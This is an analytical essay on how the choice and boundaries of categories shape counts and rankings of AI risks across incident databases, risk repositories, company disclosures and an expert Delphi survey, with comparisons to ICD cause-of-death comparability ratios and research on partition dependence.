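Low precision lowers a corrected count, although Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision "get large upward corrections". The usual correction raises a count only when recall is lower than precision, so at 13 percent precision the classifier would have to miss more than 87 percent of the genuine cases for the count to rise.

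Elsewhere they correctly say that a category with 30 percent precision looks busier than it is. So the sentence about upward corrections is probably either a mistake in the explanation or a description of the effect of their very low recall assumptions. It doesn't show that the calculation was wrong. The code and data are public, so others can check which way each category moved.

The other inconsistency matters more. Lambros and Wilson say that three language models voted on each record and labeled 2,394 of them out of scope. Later they say that the classifier used for the ranking gives every record a named risk, never "out of scope". Both statements can be true only if there were two sets of labels.

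The published files support this explanation. One contains a single classifier's label for each of the 6,639 records, and another contains three models' votes on 6,142 of them. If the ranking used the single classifier's labels, the 2,394 records that the three models rejected still count toward named risks. This would also help explain why hundreds of software flaws were classified as weaponised abuse. But the analysis doesn't mention two sets of labels, and it describes the three models as "our classifier".

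### Would a better classifier change the order?

Lambros and Wilson argue that the ranking does not depend on which classifier they used. They had four language models label the test records again. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was between 0.691 and 0.744, compared with 0.863 for the original classifier. Lambros and Wilson also compared the original classifier's ranking of the categories with the ranking from human labels for 1,200 records. The rank correlation was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order. With about 20 categories, a category's position could still typically differ by around two places between the rankings.

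This is reasonable evidence that the original classifier reproduces the human reviewer's order. It is weaker evidence of what a better classifier would do, because all four alternatives did worse on the main test. They also date from 2024 or 2025, so they were old by August 2026. Three of them are apparently the same models that produced the votes described earlier.

The human labels are another weak point, because one reviewer, the project's own author, made all 1,200. He labelled each record before seeing the models' votes and disagreed with their consensus 75 percent of the time. After seeing the votes, he overruled the consensus on 553 records, or 46 percent. If the first figure covers all 1,200, he switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. He may have had good reasons, but a second reviewer might have chosen different labels. In a separate check, the classifier reproduced only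 26 percent of the labels in a collection of 46 incidents involving AI agents.

Most importantly for the ranking, this comparison tests the classifier but not the category boundaries, because every model used the same 20 definitions. If the reviewer and a model both file a political deepfake under misinformation, the model gets credit, even though weaponised abuse would have been just as defensible. Even a correlation of 1 would therefore not show that misinformation belongs in second place.

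To test the boundaries, someone would have to sort the same records under different rules. One version could file every deepfake under misinformation, another could file every deepfake under weaponised abuse, and a third could merge the overlapping categories. If misinformation stayed near the top in each version where it still existed, its rank would be much more convincing. Lambros and Wilson have published enough text and labels for others to try this.

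### How death statistics measure a change of categories

Health statisticians have run this kind of test for decades. They classify deaths using the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). New editions add diseases, move conditions between groups and change the rules for choosing a cause when a death certificate lists several. The United States replaced the ninth edition (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10) starting with deaths in 1999, and the number of categories rose from about 5,000 to 8,000.

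To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80 percent of that year's total. Coders had already classified them under ICD-9. The researchers classified them again under ICD-10, mostly with software. They then calculated a *comparability ratio* for each cause:

Comparability ratio = deaths under the new edition ÷ deaths under the old edition

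A ratio of 1.10 means the new edition assigns 10 percent more deaths to that cause. Since the deaths are the same, the difference comes entirely from classification.

The preliminary ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982. Pneumonia often develops from another illness or an injury, and under ICD-10 coders must choose that other condition in many more cases. The preliminary ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536. Under ICD-9, coders needed a definite diagnosis and put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, but under ICD-10 they count these terms as Alzheimer's. The final ratios in the CDC's *Comparability ratio* are very similar, at 0.6974 and 1.5812.

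The top five causes stayed in the same order, with heart disease first and cancer second. The next five changed:

| Rank | 1996 deaths under ICD-9 | Same deaths under ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pneumonia and influenza | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV | Alzheimer's disease |
| 9 | Suicide | HIV |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7 percent, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, the number to expect under the new rules. The real fall was therefore about 0.7 percent, but without the ratio a reader would have thought that pneumonia had suddenly become much less deadly.

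The new edition came with a new list of causes of death for published statistics, which grouped some deaths differently. For instance, it separated accidents from the adverse effects of medical treatment, which the old list had combined. Anderson and colleagues applied the new groups to the ICD-9 data as well, so that the ratios would measure only the changes in classification and coding rules.

A ratio of 1 shows that a total stayed the same, but large numbers of deaths may have moved in and out of the category. Cancer's ratio was 1.0068 even though many deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer and others from cancer to HIV. Ratios can also go out of date. Doctors reported Alzheimer's-type dementia more often after 1996, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for Alzheimer's could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999.

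### Which causes can be ranked

The CDC ranks causes of death from a published list of 113. Its rules exclude "Other" categories, vague groups such as "symptoms, signs, and abnormal clinical and laboratory findings", and the parts of any subtotal that is itself ranked. The CDC then ranks the remaining causes by number of deaths. Tied causes share a rank, and the next rank stays empty.

Similar rules would prevent some poor comparisons between AI harms. A tracker could rank fraud or the whole Malicious Actors domain, but not both in one list. It would leave out-of-scope records unranked but should still publish how many there are, since a new kind of harm may first appear among them.

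Sorting the same deaths by a different list of causes can change which cause ranks first. In *Dashboard With Bump Charts to Visualize the Changes in the Rankings*, Tai, Chi and colleagues (2023) applied two lists of causes to US deaths from 1999 to 2021. The official US list had 52 rankable causes, and heart disease and cancer ranked first and second every year. The WHO list had 65 because it divides heart disease, cancer and accidents into narrower causes. On that list, COVID-19 was the leading cause in 2021, ahead of one form of heart disease.

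The difference between the two lists was especially large for dementia. Among women, it ranked first on the WHO list from 2014 to 2020. The US list counts only Alzheimer's disease, which ranked fourth or fifth in those years. Rank can also be a poor guide to size. Between 2013 and 2020, dementia rose from second to first while its share of deaths fell from 12.1 to 10.9 percent.

Residual categories can matter just as much. In *Changes in the rankings of leading causes of death* (Tai, Cheon and colleagues, 2022), dementia and Alzheimer's disease accounted for 2.9 percent of Japanese deaths in 2018 under the WHO list and 11.8 percent under a research institute's list. The institute's list defines dementia more broadly and reassigns deaths with vague causes such as "senility" to specific diseases. Reassigning OWASP's 2,394 out-of-scope records could change OWASP's ranking in the same way.

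People can also choose a category list to promote a cause. Gjertsen, Bruzzone and Griffiths (2019), in *Burden of suicide presented as one of the leading causes of death*, ranked the causes of all 4.9 million deaths in the European Union in 2014 using two lists. One list kept circulatory diseases, cancers and accidents as single groups. Circulatory diseases ranked first on it, with 37.1 percent of deaths, and suicide ranked 11th. The other list split those groups, which put stroke first with 8.5 percent and suicide 15th. They warn that someone could make suicide look more prominent by comparing all suicides with narrow types of accident or disease, and they recommend standard lists to keep funding and politics from driving the choice.

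An advocate for action on deepfakes could do the same by comparing all AI-made media with individual types of system failure. Some health agencies warn readers that grouping affects rankings. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services explains in *Death MICA*, its tool for looking up state death statistics, that cancer would rank lower if each type were counted separately, and that infectious diseases would rank higher if they were counted together.

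### Has any AI database done the same?

No AI incident database seems to have published comparability ratios, either for a change of taxonomy or for a new edition of the same one, although there have been plenty of opportunities. CSET revised its harm taxonomy, and the AI Incident Database hosts labels from both editions. Mylius described 23 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy in 2025, and the current version has 24. The MIT Tracker has added three types of harm and plans to change its model and instructions.

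*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closest to measuring how category counts change when the same records are sorted again. The researchers used a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database under both the MIT taxonomy and one from Google DeepMind. The model labelled each incident three times, and they kept categories that appeared at least twice. They wanted to compare incidents with the risks that developers and researchers anticipate, so they did not produce ratios between an old edition and a new one. In the MIT pilot, several coders labelled the same 10 incidents, but they all used the same categories, and 10 incidents would be far too few to calculate a ratio for each of 24 subdomains.

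Re-sorting should be easier for AI incidents than for deaths. A language model can relabel 1,600 incidents quickly, and the databases already have most of what re-sorting requires. Kumar and colleagues give every record in their registry of AI agent incidents a permanent number that is separate from its classification, so a later team can change the labels and still match each incident with its old category.

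Changes in category totals are hard to interpret mainly because databases often change several things at once. Suppose a tracker has 300 fraud incidents. A new model using the old definitions labels 270 incidents as fraud, and after the maintainers move sexual imagery to another category, the same model labels 189. The model change multiplies the count by 270/300 = 0.90 and the definition change multiplies it by 189/270 = 0.70, for a combined factor of 0.63. If the maintainers published only the final total, readers would see the fraud count fall by 37 percent but couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

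The maintainers would also need to run the old model again on the old definitions, because some models give different labels from one run to the next. In the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94 percent of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. With a model like Haiku, a category could shrink or grow noticeably even if nobody had changed its definition.

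The ratios would also have to come from recent incidents, because a new definition may affect today's deepfake scams differently from the frauds reported in 2021.

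## One set of categories applied to different sources

Several studies apply the MIT taxonomy to published risks, model documentation, laws and company reports and then compare the totals, whereas re-sorting applies different categories to the same records. Because the categories stay the same, differences in the totals may reflect what people in each field write about. However, the sources also differ in who labelled them and in what one record stands for, and either can create gaps that could be mistaken for differences of opinion.

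### How the MIT Repository counts risks

To build the catalogue in *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found 17,288 articles, screened nearly 8,000 with software that puts the most likely candidates first, and read 91 in full, of which 43 qualified. Experts and other readers later suggested 122 more documents, and 31 of those qualified, bringing the total to 74.

The researchers copied all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these documents as originally presented. One coder then put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain and discussed hard cases with the team. About 13 percent got no subdomain because the text was too vague or did not describe a risk.

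Each record is one heading in a framework. A framework that lists ten kinds of bias, from hiring to face recognition, would add ten records to the discrimination domain, while one that describes bias as the most serious problem in AI but gives it a single entry would add only one. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a domain's share of records shows only how often authors name its risks and how finely they divide them.

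Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, are a real example. They appear in 7 percent of the frameworks, or about five, but the subdomain has around 53 records, more than ten per framework. AI welfare appears in two frameworks and has about three records. Multi-agent risks therefore lead by roughly 18 to 1 in records but only 5 to 2 in frameworks. (These record counts are estimates. Slattery and colleagues give rounded percentages for the causes of each subdomain's risks, and only certain totals fit them. For AI welfare every figure is 33 or 67 percent, which fits three records.)

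The same method gives rough current shares for four of the seven domains: 18 percent for socioeconomic and environmental harms, 16 percent for malicious actors, 7 percent for human-computer interaction and 5 percent for misinformation. System safety, discrimination and toxicity, and privacy and security make up the other 54 percent or so, and system safety is probably the largest of the seven.

Successive versions of the same list also count separately. The 74 documents include three similar taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. A risk in all three can add three records, although one research team named it. The 2022 taxonomy was also the starting point for the MIT domains.

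### From 23 subdomains to 24

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions of the catalogue. The last column below shows the approximate number of new risks per new framework.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added (approximate) | Risks per framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
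| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The nine frameworks added in April 2025 make up 12 percent of the documents but supplied about a third of the risks. The topics they listed in detail gained a larger share of the catalogue that month, even if nobody else's view of those topics had changed. The additions add up to about 1,870, some 145 more than the current total, so either the figures are very rough or the Initiative has since removed some records.

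The taxonomy also gained a subdomain, very probably multi-agent risks, which comes last in the list. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 preprint by Hammond and colleagues, is one of the 74 documents. The Repository normally excludes documents about a single category of risk, so it would exclude a long report on AI fraud. It may have included the preprint because multi-agent risks were not yet a category.

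The announcement of the December 2025 version mentions new frameworks and new risks but no recoding of old ones. If coders applied the new multi-agent category only to the 18 frameworks added since April 2025, the five frameworks with multi-agent risks should be counted as a share of those 18 (28 percent) rather than of all 74 (7 percent). Similar risks in older frameworks might still be classified under security or lack of robustness.

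Differences in numbering can also cause mistakes. In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, the two numbers are reversed. Anyone who combined two datasets by number could confuse fraud with cyberattacks without noticing.

### Developers, researchers and incidents

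*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares three sources. The first is model cards, the short documents in which developers describe an AI model's uses and limits. The researchers collected 461,181 of them in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, and removing duplicates left 2,863.

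The other two sources were the MIT Repository, which then had 967 risks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The table shows each domain's share of each source, in percent.

| Domain | Model cards | MIT Repository | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44 | About 40 with system safety | 27 |
| System safety | 37 | About 40 with discrimination | 24 |
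| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Malicious Actors | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, which together make up 81 percent of the risks in their model cards and 51 percent of incidents. The Malicious Actors category accounts for 22 percent of incidents but 4 percent of the model card risks. Academic authors gave socioeconomic and environmental harms more than four times their share of incidents.

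The researchers call the academics' low figures for malicious use and misinformation blind spots. They consider the academics' high figure for socioeconomic harm forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. Both readings may be right, but the percentages alone can't support them, because the researchers treat the same kind of gap as foresight when the academic share is higher and as an oversight when it is lower.

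Some of the gap may also arise because people labelled the Repository's risks, while GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the incidents. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on the Repository, it matched the human labels 83 percent of the time. Of the risks that people had filed elsewhere, it put 32 in Malicious Actors and 26 in Misinformation, although the researchers argue that many of these choices were defensible.

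These disputed labels equal 3.3 and 2.7 percent of the 967 risks. The two domains' shares of incidents exceed their shares of the Repository's risks by 5 and 7 percentage points. If GPT-4o treated incidents the same way and missed few cases that people would have put in these domains, the change of coder could explain about two-thirds of the first gap and over a third of the second.

The gap for fraud is harder to explain. Fraud accounts for 15 percent of the incidents but only about 5 percent of the current Repository, estimated from rounded percentages. Fraud and disinformation together account for the domain's 22 percent of incidents, which leaves almost none for cyberattacks and weapons, though these also make up about 5 percent of the Repository. Comparing whole domains hides most of this because the academic literature's larger share of cyberattacks partly offsets its smaller share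 of fraud. The incident data end in January 2025, before much of the growth in AI scams.

It is unclear whether the figures for developers count duplicates. The researchers write that they compared all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, which would count a warning once for every card that repeats it. Yet their main percentages match those they give for the 2,863 unique risks. Removing duplicates would probably have changed the percentages more, since 96 percent of the risk sections were exact copies. Either way, the shares partly measure copying, because people who publish a modified version of a model often keep the original's risk section.

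The choice of taxonomy also matters. The researchers sorted the developers' risks again with Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for system safety, so GPT-4o put many technical faults under "representation and toxicity". That category reached more than 62 percent, compared with 44 percent for discrimination and toxicity in the MIT version. Under DeepMind's categories, developers would appear to care mainly about bias and offensive content.

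### What laws and policy documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover each subdomain. The documents come from AGORA, a collection run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. Most are English-language US government documents, and the majority are federal, so the results are weak evidence about coverage in other countries.

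The subdomains covered in the most documents are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered in the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and creativity, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

The Initiative warns that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that use the language of governance. AGORA is a collection of governance documents, so this could affect almost any of them. Coverage of governance failure seems the most likely to be overstated, because the model could easily mistake a bill that sets up an oversight board for a discussion of inadequate oversight.

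Legislators may appear to neglect multi-agent risks because the category is new. Its late addition to the taxonomy could distort the Repository, whose coders worked through the documents in batches, but it should matter less here if the model rated every document against the full list, as it appears to have done. The age of the documents probably matters more, since lawmakers could hardly have written much about groups of AI agents before such systems were in common use. A general rule on testing AI may also apply to those groups without mentioning them.

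Newness explains the other low scores less well. Environmental harm was already in the 2022 taxonomy on which the MIT domains are based, yet few AGORA documents cover it. A count by year would help explain the low total for multi-agent risks. If coverage rises sharply in the newest documents, the low total mostly reflects older texts. If even recent bills on AI agents omit the subject, neglect is the better explanation.

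### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for the 24 risks in public documents from 200 companies. They chose the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. This leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that were not publicly traded when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. The 539 documents include an annual report from every company, along with sustainability reports, AI policies and similar material.

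A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. Among the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk, and the average was 2.9 risks. The researchers estimate that 38 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged any. The table shows the ten risks acknowledged most often and the percentage of companies that acknowledged each.

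| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | 18.5 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 35 | 16.1 |
| Fraud and scams | 29 | 11.0 |
| Loss of privacy | 26 | 11.6 |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25 | 10.6 |
| Lack of transparency | 19 | 7.3 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18 | 3.6 |
| False information | 16 | 8.8 |
| Environmental harm | 16 | 6.1 |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15 | 2.4 |

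Disinformation came next, acknowledged by 12 percent of the largest 100 companies, and no other risk reached 10 percent. Only one of these companies acknowledged multi-agent risks. None acknowledged concentration of power, competitive races between developers, the loss of a shared sense of reality, or AI welfare. Of the 13 companies in this group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals.

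Some of these labels are easy to misread. A bank that warns of hackers using AI falls under "cyberattacks and weapons", along with any company worried about biological weapons. A publisher that mentions copyright would probably fall under the devaluation of human creativity.

The order also depends on how the taxonomy divides crime. A merged category for fraud and cyberattacks would cover between 35 and 64 of the largest 100 companies, depending on how many acknowledged both. It would overtake discrimination if at least 7 companies acknowledged fraud but not cyberattacks. The boundary between the two is hard to draw. In the study's worked example, Intel warns that language models can produce misinformation, phishing emails and social engineering attacks. That sentence gets only the fraud label, although phishing is also a common way to begin a cyberattack and false information has its own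 subdomain.

To test the labels, the researchers compared a language model with human coders on 500 passages. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. But these scores cover only whether a passage acknowledges *any* AI risk. They are stronger evidence for the finding that many companies acknowledge no AI risk than for the ranking of the 24 risks.

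The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure agreement on which risks a passage mentions. It was between 0.51 and 0.76 for a model and a person, and between 0.48 and 0.64 for two people. With that much disagreement, the six-company gap between cyberattacks and fraud could easily come from the coding. A person reviewed the evidence for every company and risk before the final count. This should have removed many wrong labels but probably corrected fewer omissions, since the review started from the model's classifications.

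### Are these gaps in attention?

The MIT AI Risk Navigator, a website launched in April 2026, puts published risks, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain on one page. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) invites researchers to look for domains with extensive academic coverage but few incidents, and the reverse. It also cautions that each incident has only one domain, though many span several, and that the governance documents lean towards the United States.

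Assigning each incident to a single domain affects some categories more than others. If a chatbot leaks a customer's medical history to a scammer, the incident counts under only one category, while a company that describes the same danger can count under both fraud and privacy. Privacy and security make up 8 percent of the incidents in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, while 26 percent of the largest companies acknowledge loss of privacy. Part of that difference may come from incidents that involved privacy but fit another category better.

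The percentages also have different meanings. Shares of incidents or published risks must add up to 100, so if developers deleted every warning about discrimination and toxicity from their model cards, the share for Malicious Actors would rise from 4 to about 7 percent, even with no new warnings about crime. The company figures don't have this problem, because a company's mention of bias doesn't lower the figure for fraud.

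A document's purpose also affects which risks it covers. Companies use annual reports to tell investors what could hurt the business, so they are unlikely to warn there that the company itself might become too powerful. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on the public. That is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but weaker evidence that their managers have never thought about concentration of power. The developer of a small speech-recognition model also has little reason to discuss the future of employment in its model card.

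A simple comparison of sources can mislead readers about environmental harm. It makes up 3 or 4 percent of the Repository, while AIID's entry rules exclude most such cases. A reader of the Navigator might wrongly conclude that academics exaggerate the problem or that journalists ignore it. Sixteen percent of large companies acknowledge environmental harm, which suggests that the subject is not obscure.

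The sources are not fully independent either. Among the frameworks the Repository added in December 2025, one is based on 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and another on 135 incidents involving chatbots. If more frameworks draw on incident reports in future, the gap between the Repository and the incident databases will narrow even if academics' own priorities stay the same.

A fairer test would use the same coder for random samples from every source, allow several labels per record, and count each framework once per subdomain, however many entries it has. Fraud might well still be underrepresented in the academic literature, since the gap is about threefold and the known labelling errors are much smaller. The gap for environmental harm would remain even with perfect labels until AIID changed its entry rules.

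## How category lists affect expert judgment

A survey of experts can avoid some of these gaps, because experts can consider harms that no database includes and no newspaper has reported. But a survey also needs a list of risks to ask about. Splitting a category in a survey can change the answers, whereas splitting one in a database leaves the records the same. Psychologists have measured such changes in the answers of car mechanics, doctors and recruiters.

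### What people miss when a list is incomplete

A *fault tree* sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper) used one for a car that won't start, with seven branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cases belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the branches missing, so they should have assigned the cases from those branches to "all other problems", the residual category.

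When the tree omitted branches, people moved few of the cases from those branches into the residual category. Students who saw the full tree put about 8 percent of cases in that category. Students who saw a tree with three branches missing should have put about 47 percent there, but they put only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics did better, but their residual category still grew only about half as much as it should have.

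Fischhoff and colleagues also showed some participants a single branch as two, and these participants judged the two together to be more important than others judged the single branch. Adding detail without dividing a branch had only a small effect. If experts on AI behave the same way, splitting fraud into investment scams and romance scams would make fraud as a whole seem more serious, even if each new category ranked lower than fraud had.

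Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the residual category. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or trust that the list's creator included everything important. Specialists should be less likely to miss causes, but a respected university's name on the list could make them more likely to trust that it is complete.

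### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with an alternative A, is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. Naming the parts of a hypothesis usually brings more evidence to mind, so its support goes up.

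Suppose an expert's support is 4 for "fraud" and 6 for "any other AI harm". The expert would give fraud a probability of 4/10, or 40 percent. If the question names investment scams, romance scams and other fraud, total support for fraud might rise to 5, which gives 5/11, or about 45 percent. If the question instead names several of the other harms, their total support might rise to 8, and fraud would fall to 4/12, or about 33 percent.

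Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested how the list of possible diagnoses affects doctors' probability estimates. In the study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100 percent.

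| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (calculated from the other two) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"None of the above" already covered the three added diagnoses, but naming them added 19 points to the combined estimate for everything except the two diagnoses on both lists, gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. The estimate for gastroenteritis fell by about half and the estimate for ectopic pregnancy by only about a fifth, so the longer list nearly closed the gap between them.

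Longer lists can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. Twenty percent would have ordered one when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Support theory doesn't fit every experiment. It implies that the probabilities people give to two complementary outcomes, such as surviving and dying, should add up to 100 percent. Another 149 medical students gave probabilities that totaled 99 percent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports totals both above and below 100 percent and proposes a revised theory. The formula is therefore best treated as an approximation, but the doctors' answers show the effect of a longer list even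 if the formula is wrong.

### Estimates and budgets drawn towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005) describe a related bias in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every option on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point is 25 percent each for four options and 10 percent each for ten. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because people's estimates depend on how the list divides the possibilities.

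Even the wording of a question can suggest a different division of the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, 49 percent of answers to questions worded the second way were exactly the equal share (one in seven, for example), compared with 19 percent for questions worded the first way.

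Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker version of the original effect in most of the questions about probability, but no consistent effect in one of those questions or in an experiment where people chose between two bets. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias remains when people are asked for a range instead of a single number.

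People also tend to spread money and other choices evenly across the categories they are shown. Suppose a foundation has €1.2 million for work on fraud, disinformation and privacy. Equal shares would give each €400,000. If the list instead shows investment scams, romance scams, identity fraud, disinformation and privacy, equal shares are €240,000, and the three kinds of fraud together receive €720,000. Splitting fraud into three categories has raised its budget by 80 percent without any new information about fraud.

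The evidence that grouping options affects people's choices is mixed. Ding and Feldman describe a 2005 study in which people picked sweets from three bowls and spread their choices across the bowls as well as across the types of sweet. One later team found no such effect, but a larger replication in 2024 did find it. In another study, researchers sorted job applicants by a trait such as nationality or university, and recruiters chose a group that was more varied on that trait. Experienced recruiters did the same.

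Expertise reduces these biases but does not remove them. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree made more accurate estimates, but they still did not fully adjust for missing branches. The effect on budgets was also weaker among people with relevant experience. Specialists in AI risk should therefore be less influenced by a category list than students would be. But they have less evidence to draw on than mechanics or doctors, who have seen many cars or patients and found out what was wrong with them.

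### The 2026 Delphi study

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who the others are. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may change their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rank the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and more than three-quarters were from Europe or North America. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

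For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first case.

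| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could let an AI system cause mass harm. Competitive dynamics refers to developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

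The order by average severity means very little, because first and fifth place differ by only 0.05. Experts would create a difference that size by moving 5 of their 100 points up one level. The precautions in the second scenario lowered each risk's average by 0.36 to 0.53, roughly seven to eleven times the gap between first and fifth place.

The chances of catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals include 17.5 percent. Dangerous capabilities still probably ranks above false information on this measure. The gap between them is 8.7 points, and if different experts had rated the two, its 95 percent interval would run from about 2 to 15 points. The estimates are too uncertain to rank categories that are closer together, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

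Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also change which risks make the top five. The experts put that chance at about 17 percent for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and about 14 percent for governance failure. False information would then rank seventh at best. With precautions, the only risks above 10 percent are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Fraud leads the MIT Tracker's counts but is in none of these top fives. These results are compatible because the Tracker counts what the press has reported, while the experts judged how bad things could get by 2030.

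Summaries of the study list the most severe risks in different orders. A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives them as "dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weaponization". MIT Sloan, the university's business school, puts weapons before competitive dynamics. The study's executive summary omits competitive dynamics from its list of the highest-severity risks but includes false information, which scored lower. With differences this small, none of these versions misleads readers much unless they take the order seriously.

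### The severity scale is a list too

The five levels of harm could themselves affect the answers. Equal shares would put 20 percent on each level, including catastrophe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce partition dependence, describes a judged probability as a mixture of a person's evidence and a starting belief in equal shares. A simple version for n options is:

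Reported probability = (1 − w) × considered probability + w × (1/n)

The weight w is how much an expert's reported estimate depends on the equal share. Suppose an expert's considered estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the equal share is 20 percent, and w is one-third. The expert would report ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 20, or 10 percent.

The bias could affect the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It would raise low estimates and barely change those already near 20 percent, so it could put more risks above the 10 percent line and make the risks look more alike, without necessarily changing their order. The published averages don't show whether this happened. Saeri and colleagues call the line a reference point rather than an objective threshold, and accept that small changes to the scale could move a risk across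 it.

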